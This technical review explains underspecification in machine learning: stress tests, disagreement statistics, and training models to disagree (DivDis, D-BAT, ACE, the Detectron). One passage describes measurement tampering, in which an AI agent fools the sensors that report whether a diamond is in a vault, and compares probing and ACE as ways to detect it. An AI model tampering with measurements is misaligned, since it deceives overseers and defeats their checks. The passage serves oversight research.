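A larger held-out set from the same source doesn't solve this problem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from such data. Suppose two rules fit all the data but give different answers on 40% of the altered inputs a tester might create. A learner sees the same data whichever rule is correct, so however large the dataset is, its answers must be wrong on at least 20% of the altered inputs under at least one of the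 two rules.

Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated this with images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the left one of the other two; otherwise it selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could work out the label from either shape or color. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based label on 26% of the edited images, because the networks had learned to rely on color. In another version, one training digit in ten had a random color, and the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew.

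### Three kinds of stress test

Developers therefore need inputs on which rules that agree on the training data give different outputs. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can supply them.

A *stratified* test divides ordinary held-out data into groups and compares a model's performance across them. For example, D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of skin-condition classifiers on people with different skin types. This requires no new inputs, but it works only if the held-out data already contain cases on which the rules give different answers.

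A *shifted* test uses inputs that differ from the training data in some deliberate way. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and ImageNet-C contains copies of its test photographs with added defects such as pixelation or simulated snow. ObjectNet has new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. A shifted test for CoinRun would put the coin in random places.

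A *contrastive* test compares matched inputs that differ in one respect, such as two copies of a level with the coin in different places. If an agent ends both levels at the right-hand wall, the coin's position didn't affect where it ended up in those levels. D'Amour and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, using sentences such as "a doctor is walking," "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking".

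Shifted tests can expose a rule that nobody suspected, but they often change many things at once, which makes a conflict hard to explain. Conflicts on contrastive tests are easier to explain, but the tester has to decide in advance what to change. One reasonable approach is to use a shifted test to find conflicts, look at what the disputed inputs have in common, and then build matched pairs to check the suspected cause.

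The score should measure the behavior that differs between the rules. Two models that follow different rules can have the same accuracy, so comparing accuracy can miss the difference. In the coin game, the share of levels in which an agent runs past a reachable coin is more informative than its total reward, which also falls when the agent hits an enemy.

### The founding experiment

D'Amour and colleagues carried out the founding experiment for this method. They retrained a model several times, changing only a small part of the procedure, such as the seed, and confirmed that held-out performance was nearly equal. They then ran stress tests relevant to the model's intended use and measured how much the results varied across the models.

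They applied it to 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier. The BiT copies all started from one model pretrained on a much bigger image collection and differed only in how fine-tuning began and proceeded.

| Models | Result | ImageNet | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
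| 50 ResNet-50 | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | 75.9% (0.11) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| 50 ResNet-50 | Mean pairwise disagreement | 16.0% | – | – | 50.9% |
| 30 BiT | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | 86.2% (0.09) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| 30 BiT | Mean pairwise disagreement | 6.4% | – | – | 25.3% |

The ResNets were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Their disagreement rate also rose from 16% on ImageNet to 51% on ObjectNet.

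D'Amour and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, which produced 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they had each model rate how similar a sentence about a person in that profession was to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. They compared the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in the profession in the United States.

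The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so their reliance on gender stereotypes varied widely, but their scores on the ordinary task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The training data evidently allowed good performance with either strong or weak reliance on stereotypes.

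### Three checks on the result

A spread in stress-test scores can have several causes, so D'Amour and colleagues check three properties before they attribute it to underspecification.

They first compare the size of the variation with either the spread on held-out data or some outside standard. For example, on StereoSet, which tests whether language models prefer stereotyped sentences, the overall scores of the five pretrained BERT models spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard spanned less than that, though they differed in size, design and training data.

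Next, held-out accuracy should not predict performance on the stress test. If the models with the best held-out accuracy also do best on the stress test, the tolerance may have been too loose, and some models may just be better. For the BERT models, the rank correlation between ordinary performance and reliance on stereotypes was only 0.21 on sentence similarity and 0.08 on pronouns. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two scores put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) For BiT, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and ObjectNet was 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so part of the spread in its ObjectNet scores may reflect ordinary differences in quality.

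In genetic prediction, many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a linked group with little effect on its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that used different representatives from each group. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on non-British ones, and a model's rank on the first group barely predicted its rank on the second (rank correlation 0.135).

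The last property is systematic difference: the models differ in a pattern related to the application. Two eye-disease classifiers, trained identically except for the fine-tuning seed, gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on images from a fifth type absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues also looked for the main way the similarity scores varied across 20 BERT models with the same pretraining. At its extremes, this variation matched gender stereotypes about professions, with only some models treating "man" and "nurse" as contradictory.

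### How much disagreement to expect from ordinary error

The rise from 16% disagreement on ImageNet to 51% on ObjectNet is weaker evidence than it looks. The ResNets classified only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly, and with 1,000 possible labels, two models that are both wrong can easily choose different ones. ObjectNet also covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes. On ImageNet photographs from those classes, the ResNets already disagreed 24.5% of the time, so disagreement roughly doubled for the same kinds of object.

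One useful baseline is the disagreement between two models whose mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide a formula for it. If two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, there are $k$ classes, and wrong answers are spread evenly, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}.$$

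The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both give the same wrong answer. The ResNets' accuracies give an expected disagreement of 42% on ImageNet and 93% on ObjectNet, but the observed rates were only 16% and 51%.

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ can then be put on a scale that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

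A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated models would show. The ResNets' value falls from 0.62 on ImageNet to 0.45 on ObjectNet, and BiT's falls from 0.75 to 0.65. These declines are much smaller than a threefold or fourfold rise in raw disagreement.

An earlier version of this correction, *error consistency*, comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people. It counts two answers as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. According to Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, a value of 0.45 for equally accurate models is what would result if one model copied 45% of its answers from the other and gave the rest independently.

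Unrelated mistakes are an unrealistic baseline for retrained copies of one model, however, because some inputs, such as blurry photographs, are difficult for all of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) restates a theorem that allows for differences in difficulty. Suppose that among the pictures that 30% of training runs label "cat", 30% are cats, and that the same holds for every class and percentage. Two runs will then disagree, on average, exactly as often as one run is wrong. This would be true even if every run had learned the same rule with some random variation.

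The ResNets disagreed less often than this condition predicts, but by nearly the same factor on both datasets. Their disagreement rate was 66% of their error rate on ImageNet and 69% on ObjectNet. For BiT, the ratio rose from 46% to 53%. Most of the rise in disagreement therefore tracks the rise in error. But models that follow different rules also make more errors on inputs where the rules give different answers, so the disagreement rate can't show whether there is an open rule.

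### Separating noise from an open rule

Random mistakes on one input are little help in predicting mistakes on the next, whereas a model that follows a different rule will depart from the others repeatedly. For example, suppose a large group of agents plays 100 CoinRun levels with displaced coins. In one case, each agent has an independent 50% chance of missing each coin. In another, half the agents always take the coin and half never do. In both cases, two agents picked at random will disagree on about half the levels on average. But in the first case the agents will collect around 50 coins each, with a standard deviation of 5, while in the second each will collect either 100 or none.

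A *permutation test* uses this difference. For each photograph, a tester records how many models got it right, then randomly reassigns those successes among the models. This preserves each photograph's difficulty but removes any tendency of particular models to do better than others across the photographs. The tester repeats the shuffle many times, recalculating every model's accuracy each time, and counts how often the shuffled accuracies vary at least as much as the real ones.

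D'Amour and colleagues compared their results with this random distribution of errors. If errors were random, a spread as large as the observed one on ObjectNet would have a probability of 0.002 for the ResNets and less than 0.001 for BiT. On ImageNet the probabilities were 0.203 and 0.474, so the spread there is consistent with noise. Some models were therefore genuinely better than others on ObjectNet, but the test doesn't show by how much.

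Jordan estimates the size of the genuine differences. Let $p_i$ be the share of training runs that get input $i$ wrong. If errors on different inputs are independent, the variance of the error rate across runs on $n$ inputs should be

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Any variance beyond this comes from runs that do consistently better or worse than others. Multiplying the excess by $n/(n-1)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. Jordan applied the method to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet and about five times as large, though still small, on ObjectNet, at 0.179 points.

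The evidence from pixelated photographs is much stronger. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs, so at 19.7% accuracy, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. The ResNets' standard deviation was 2.4 points. Their low accuracy on these images can't explain why some models were consistently better than others.

A consistent difference in accuracy still doesn't identify a rule, since some models may just be more accurate on poor images. Testing whether the difference carries over to other inputs that test the same suspected rule helps. Jordan compared results on several altered versions of ImageNet. Two contain many sketch-like images, and accuracy on one explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. For every other pair of datasets, the figure was below 1%. The models seem to have differed in something specific to sketches.

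The same reasoning applies to groups within a test set. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels in their test of ten skin-condition classifiers to see whether random groups of the same size would vary as much as the real ones. The probability was 0.03 for skin type IV and 0.29 for type II. With four skin types tested, chance alone would give at least one result of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time, so the finding for type IV needs a second test.

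Repeated labels can help show whether models disagree because the correct answer is uncertain. If ten people independently label a picture and split six to four between "cat" and "dog", a similar split among models may come from the picture. If all ten people say "cat" and the models split, the split is unlikely to come from an unclear label, although the picture may still be hard for the models. Repeated labels are not always available. For example, a borrower either repays a loan or defaults, and nobody can run the same loan again to see how much luck was involved.

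Another check is to make small, irrelevant changes to an input and see whether each model's answer changes. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) scores a prediction by combining how strongly an ensemble favors one answer with how much each model's output varies under such changes. If a model's answer flips, the input is probably near the boundary between two classes, where even models that follow the same rule may disagree. Disagreement is better evidence that the models follow different rules when each model keeps its answer despite the changes.

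A matched control can show whether agents disagree because a test is hard or because their goals differ. If a tester moves the coin from the wall to a new ledge, the agents may split because some of them can't climb ledges. To check this, the tester can leave the coin at the wall and put the same ledge on the only route to it. If all the agents climb the ledge there and split only when the coin is on it, a lack of climbing skill doesn't explain the split. The tester could instead train the agents to reach a coin on the ledge, but that is more complicated and changes the agents.

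All these comparisons need enough inputs to be reliable. Klein and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for error consistency by bootstrapping the test set. Even with 400 inputs, the 95% interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap that earlier work had reported between people and machines. When they reanalyzed two popular benchmarks, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between image models were not statistically significant.

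### Finding the smallest change that separates two rules

A tester who chooses stress tests by hand may miss the change that matters. Khanzadeh and colleagues developed Interventional Separation Selection to search for that change. The method starts with a list of candidate *causal models*, which specify how each variable in a system depends on the others. The candidates are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they all fit the observed data. But they may predict different results for an *intervention*, which sets some variables to chosen values, as when a tester moves a coin.

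Every intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from the observed situation:

$$c = \sum_{s \in S} w_s\, \mathbf{1}[a_s \ne x_s],$$

where $S$ is the set of variables the tester sets, $x_s$ is the observed value of variable $s$, $a_s$ is its new value, and $w_s$ is the price of changing it. For continuous variables such as color, the cost can depend on the size of the change. The *separation cost* of two candidates is the cost of the cheapest intervention on which their predictions differ.

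The method finds the least resource-intensive intervention that separates at least two remaining candidates, tries it on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no intervention within a resource limit $R$ separates any of the remaining candidates.

In CoinRun, the candidates might be "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right". Suppose moving the coin has a penalty of 1 and moving the wall has a penalty of 3. The method would move the coin first. If the agent ignores the coin, "reach the coin" is ruled out. With a penalty limit of 1, the method would then stop, because the other two candidates predict the same behavior whenever the wall stays in place. With a limit of 3, it would also move the wall to the far left and check which way the agent runs.

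When the method stops, it certifies that every surviving candidate agrees with the real system on all permitted interventions up to the cost limit. The candidates may still differ on more expensive interventions, so the certificate doesn't necessarily identify a single rule. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The true causal model is on the initial list of candidates.
- The tester can observe the system's response exactly, or within a known margin of error.
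- The tester knows which variables can directly affect which others, and how random variation enters the system.
- For an exact search, there are finitely many permitted interventions. With continuous variables, the candidates must also have a simple mathematical form.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 18 networks for the three-digit task, using ten images for each. They built the networks so that a single internal unit represented each digit, which let them write down the candidate causal models. The method could recolor a digit or replace it with one of the other size. With a cost limit of 0.5, it needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, at a total cost of 4.0. The total cost was 5.3 when choosing at random among interventions that separated the candidates, and 33.9 when choosing at random among all interventions. When the true model was among the candidates, all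 1,728 runs produced correct certificates.

The results were much worse when the list was incomplete. In three of the networks, the first digit affected the output through a path that bypassed the unit every candidate relied on. When the tester could also set that unit directly, 97% of runs with a cost limit of 1 ended in a false certificate. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so there was no disagreement to trigger a test of it.

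This is a serious obstacle for large networks, where nobody can list every plausible causal model and a concept may be spread over many units. Finding the smallest intervention that separates the candidates can also take exponential time in the worst case. Developers could still search for the smallest edit that makes two members of an ensemble disagree. That would give them a useful test input, but it would come with no guarantee because the list of candidates is incomplete.

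Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend checking certificates with random interventions, including ones on which the candidates agree. Twenty such checks exposed 69% of the false certificates in the bypass experiment. A tester needs about 30 random checks for a 95% chance of catching a certificate that fails on 10% of the permitted interventions, and more if it fails less often.

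## Training models to disagree on purpose

Retraining with new seeds can miss rules that the training procedure rarely produces, such as "reach the coin" in CoinRun. To find such rules, developers may have to train the models to disagree with each other.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) shows how much training classifiers to disagree can improve accuracy. It used Waterbirds-CC, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. In the training pictures, the bird always matches the background, so a classifier can learn to use either one. In the test pictures, the two can conflict. *Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four bird and background combinations it classifies least accurately. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using a few labeled test pictures to pick the better network raised this only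 to 36.0%. The better of two classifiers trained to disagree, chosen in the same way, reached 82.4%.

Methods of this type add a second term to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on labeled data} + \alpha \times \text{agreement on unlabeled data}.$$

The labeled data come from the familiar setting, and the unlabeled data come from a new one where the candidate rules may conflict. Nobody has to name the rules or label the new data. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly training favors disagreement.

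The methods differ mainly in how they measure agreement, and each measure assumes something about the share of unlabeled inputs on which the candidate rules differ. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the *mix rate*.

### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several *heads*, separate output layers that share the rest of the network. In their running example, the labeled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head could learn to sort by animal and another by background, and they would disagree only on a picture such as a cow in the desert.

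Simply rewarding opposite answers may not produce such a pair. A head that reverses every answer another head gives on the new pictures disagrees with it completely but relies on the same features. DivDis therefore aims for statistical independence, where knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Its objective is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

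$L(f_i)$ is the loss of head $i$ on the labeled data, and $\hat y_i$ is its prediction on an unlabeled input. The middle term is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The last term keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't become independent by labeling every input "cow".

If two independent rules label shares $a$ and $b$ of the unlabeled pictures "cow", their mix rate, the share of pictures on which they differ, is $a(1-b) + (1-a)b$. This equals 0.5 if either rule labels half the pictures "cow", but only 0.18 if both label 10% of them "cow". When the real rules differ more or less often than independent rules would, the loss pushes the heads away from the real rules.

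### D-BAT: opposite answers

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate models one after another. The first model trains in the ordinary way. The next one fits the same labeled data while also minimizing, on average over the unlabeled inputs,

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class 1. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that answers drawn from these probabilities differ. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the new model gives it 0.1 instead, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The penalty reaches zero only when the models confidently contradict each other on every unlabeled input, so D-BAT's loss assumes a mix rate of 1.

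Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT works in a simplified case with two features, such as color and shape, that predict the label equally well. If the first model uses only color and the unlabeled data contain the features in new combinations, the next model will use only shape. They also tested D-BAT on handwritten digits whose color always matched the digit in training. When the colors were random at test time, a model trained the ordinary way classified 12.3% of the digits correctly, and the better D-BAT model classified 90.2% correctly.

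The assumption is less strict in practice than in the formula. Another of their datasets paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a picture of a coat or a dress. The two rules differed on only about half of the unlabeled pairs, but D-BAT still classified the clothing with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for ordinary training. A small $\alpha$ probably helps by allowing some agreement between models. According to Daniels and colleagues, D-BAT's developers found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

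### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE for rules that may differ on only some of the unlabeled inputs. The developer sets a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. Training then pushes the heads to disagree on that share of the inputs, specifically the ones where they already disagree most.

For two heads and $N$ unlabeled inputs, let $k$ be $N\bar r/2$, rounded down. The loss on the unlabeled data is

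$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\log p_1(x) - \log(1-p_2(x))\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\log(1-p_1(x)) - \log p_2(x)\big].$$

$T_{10}$ contains the $k$ inputs most likely to get a 1 from head 1 and a 0 from head 2, and $T_{01}$ contains the $k$ inputs most likely to get the reverse. Both heads are also trained with the usual loss on the labeled data.

Suppose the heads have trained briefly on cows and camels, and a batch has eight unlabeled images. The probabilities below are invented.

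| Image | Head 1: P(cow) | Head 2: P(cow) | P(head 1 cow, head 2 camel) | P(head 1 camel, head 2 cow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 2. Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3. Cow on grass | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 4. Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5. Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 6. Camel on sand | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
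| 7. Cow on sand | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 8. Camel on grass | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

With $\bar r = 0.25$, $k$ is 1, so the loss uses only the image with the highest value in each of the last two columns. These are image 7 (0.36) and image 8 (0.48). For image 7, the loss is $-\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.6 = 1.02$. For image 8, it is $-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 = 0.73$. The other six images add nothing, so the total is about 1.76.

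Training lowers this total by raising head 1's probabilities that image 7 is a cow and image 8 is a camel, and head 2's probabilities that image 7 is a camel and image 8 is a cow. If all four probabilities reach 0.9, the loss falls to 0.42. Head 1 is moving toward classifying by animal and head 2 by background.

If the developer had set $\bar r$ to 0.5, $k$ would be 2 and the loss would also include images 1 and 3. Both show a cow on grass, so the animal and the background both indicate a cow. One head would have to label each image a camel, which neither rule supports.

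A perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier differ on two of the batch's eight images, so ACE's loss with $\bar r = 0.25$ would be zero for them. DivDis would give them a mutual information penalty of 0.19 bits, because each classifier's answers still help to predict the other's. D-BAT's penalty would be infinite, because both assign full probability to the same answer on six images.

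Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules minimizes ACE's loss whenever the lower bounds are no higher than the true rates of disagreement. The correct pair minimizes the DivDis and D-BAT losses only at the mix rate each method assumes. But a minimal loss doesn't guarantee that the heads have found the correct rules, because two heads that differed on images 7 and 8 for some irrelevant reason would have an equally low loss.

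The developer still has to choose $\bar r$ without knowing the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the highest one that doesn't clearly worsen the loss on held-out data. This method gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on more realistic images, but they set their threshold using the true mix rates.

### How the three methods compare

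Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods on six datasets with a *complete* spurious correlation, meaning that an unintended rule fits every training example. One dataset consisted of points in a plane, and two others paired handwritten digits with pictures of clothes or vehicles. The remaining three were Waterbirds-CC, celebrity photographs in which hair color matched gender, and a language task in which negation words matched contradictions.

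The experiment varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 and measured how accurately the two heads captured both rules, compared with ordinary training. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT did best at 1.0.

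D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it performs poorly when neither rule is much simpler than the other, since the first model may then use a blend of both, leaving the next model no clear rule to disagree with. The tuning may also have disadvantaged D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues chose the strength of each method's disagreement term by that method's total held-out loss, which they acknowledge suits DivDis and D-BAT less well than ACE.

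They used test labels to decide which head to match with which rule. The scores therefore show whether the training had produced a suitable head. They don't show that a tester without those labels could have recognized it. (Choosing the intended head requires some new information, such as a few labels from the new setting.)

A separate experiment used the original Waterbirds dataset, where the correlation is incomplete because about 5% of the training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background.

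| Method | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 90.7% ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 72.9% ± 1.3 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 74.0% ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 | 63.1% ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 68.7% ± 1.5 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is well within the uncertainty, and it disappears with the lower bound of 0.1. Lee and colleagues also reported much better results for DivDis on this dataset, between 81% and 86%, after tuning it with labeled data from the new setting. ACE has a clearer advantage on backgrounds, which may matter more for detecting an open goal because it shows that one of the heads had isolated the alternative rule.

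Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to *measurement tampering*, a problem in overseeing AI agents. Suppose several sensors report whether a diamond is in a vault. The sensors are always right on trusted examples, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that the diamond is there" fit the labels equally well. An agent may have interfered with the sensors on untrusted examples, and the task is to tell real positives from faked ones.

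The candidate rules can differ in only one direction here, because tampering makes the sensors report a diamond that is gone. Daniels and colleagues therefore used only one half of ACE's loss, with a lower bound of 0.1. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes. The researchers measured success by the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random real positive higher than a random fake. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

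The best method on both datasets was *probing*, which trains a small classifier on the internal activity of the model that predicts the measurements, to detect signs that the sensors contradict one another. Probing scored 0.985 on the vault dataset and 0.961 on a dataset of generated stories. ACE came within 0.01 of probing on the vault dataset. On the stories, it scored below probing but above DivDis and the simpler baselines.

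Probing needs examples of failed tampering, in which the agent fooled some sensors but not others. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted examples, so it might still work against an agent whose tampering always fools every sensor.

### Disagreement manufactured by training

The main objection to these methods is that a large network can fit the labeled data and still give almost any set of answers on a fixed collection of unlabeled inputs. Disagreement between two heads may therefore show only that the network is flexible.

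*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) proves that for $n$ unlabeled inputs with yes-or-no answers, there can be $2n - 1$ models that all fit the training data, agree with each other on at most half of the inputs, and are right on at most half. For example, if there are four inputs whose correct answers are all 1, seven models could answer 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Any two of them differ on at least two inputs, and none is right on more than two. A tester would see plenty of disagreement even though none of the seven had learned the correct rule.

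A model can also disagree for a systematic but irrelevant reason. Suppose the new CoinRun levels have displaced coins and, by accident, purple backgrounds. Training could produce an agent that goes right everywhere except on purple backgrounds, where it turns left. This agent does perfectly on ordinary levels and disagrees with the original agent on every new one, while ignoring the coin. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this failure occurs when recognizing the unlabeled data is easier than learning a different feature. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations.

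High held-out accuracy doesn't rule out an agent that reacts to purple backgrounds, because none appear in the held-out levels. Measuring disagreement on fresh levels from the new setting would expose an agent that had memorized particular levels, but not one that reacts to purple.

Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is less arbitrary in practice than it could be. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT produced rules that the network learns readily, even though the disagreement term could have forced it toward strange ones. Developers can also add constraints, compare the results with control data, and inspect what each model relies on.

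### Constraining which features count

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train models to respond to different features of the input. A model's *input gradient* lists how strongly its output responds to a small change in each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. For every pair of models, their method penalizes

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x), \nabla f_2(x)\big),$$

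which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. For very small random changes to the input, the two models' outputs then vary independently.

Two models can satisfy this constraint without disagreeing on any real input. Suppose an image has three numerical features: the shape of an object, its background, and a pixel pattern that is always zero in real photographs. Models with gradients $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ meet the constraint, since the dot product of these vectors is $1 - 1 = 0$. But on real photographs, both models respond only to shape, so they give identical answers.

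Teney and colleagues therefore add an *on-manifold* constraint. They use unlabeled images to estimate the directions in which natural images vary, and penalize the squared distance between each gradient and its projection onto those directions. In the example, the projection of $(1, 0, 1)$ is $(1, 0, 0)$, which gives a penalty of 1. Gradients of $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ satisfy both constraints, and models with these gradients use different features.

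They tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture alone determined the label. They then used four test sets to check whether a model could use each picture when the other three were random. An ordinary network used only the handwritten digit.

| Training method | Average accuracy of the best model for each test set |
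|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
| Independence constraint, 8 models | 63.0% |
| Independence constraint, 1,024 models | 71.9% |
| Both constraints, 8 models | 76.2% |
| Both constraints, 8 models, then fine-tuning | 84.8% |
| Training on data from each test setting | 85.5% |

Without the on-manifold constraint, the models met the independence requirement by relying on one or a few isolated pixels. Models trained with the constraint specialized in recognizable parts of the collage instead.

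The method also found alternatives that new seeds missed on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals used for tumor detection. Teney and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Changing the seed made almost no difference, and accuracy at the test hospital stayed at 68.4%. With the independence constraint, some classifiers were more accurate than this and others less, and the best reached 74.6%. Adding the on-manifold constraint raised the best result to 81.6%. The fixed network evidently contained useful features that the classifier did not use after ordinary retraining.

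The on-manifold constraint can filter out odd pixel patterns, but it wouldn't stop an agent from reacting to purple backgrounds if they were a normal part of the new setting. The constraint also depends on the images used to estimate natural variation, which in the collage experiment included the test images.

### Comparing with control data

One way to check disagreement that was trained into models is to measure how much the same training produces on familiar inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, which uses this check to detect when a classifier has been given data it may not handle reliably.

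The method starts with the classifier in use and trains further classifiers that fit the same labeled data but differ from the original on a small sample of new inputs. On those inputs, the loss rewards spreading probability evenly over every class except the one the original chose. Each new input has weight $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the sample size. With 50 new inputs, each has weight 1/51, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than classifying one more labeled example correctly.

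Each further classifier is trained to disagree with the original only on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with it. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which at least one of these classifiers differs from the original. The Detectron repeats the procedure on typically 100 samples of the same size from the familiar setting. It reports a shift if the rate on the new inputs is higher than 95% of the rates on the familiar samples.

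With ten images from an unfamiliar hospital in Camelyon17, the Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble detected it 10% of the time, and the best rival method 42%. The shift between the CIFAR-10 photographs and a newer set collected in a similar way is subtler. With ten images, the Detectron detected it 37% of the time, and ordinary ensemble disagreement 23%. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) still favors the Detectron for samples of fewer than 100.

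The experiments also confirm the objection. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the classifiers for too long, the classifiers disagreed with the original on nearly all inputs, familiar or new. The gap between the disagreement rates on familiar and new inputs was largest after about 50 batches of training and then shrank. To limit this, the researchers stop training when performance on familiar held-out data falls by more than 5%. They also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the model class is underspecified. Models from a very flexible class can disagree on familiar inputs too, which leaves a smaller gap to detect.

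The Detectron's baseline wouldn't expose the agent that reacts to purple, because purple backgrounds would raise the disagreement rate above its value on familiar data. The Detectron would correctly detect a shift, but that doesn't mean the goal is underdetermined. A matched control, such as purple levels with the coin at the wall, would be more useful. Agents that differ over the coin should behave alike on those levels, while agents that differ over purple should still disagree.

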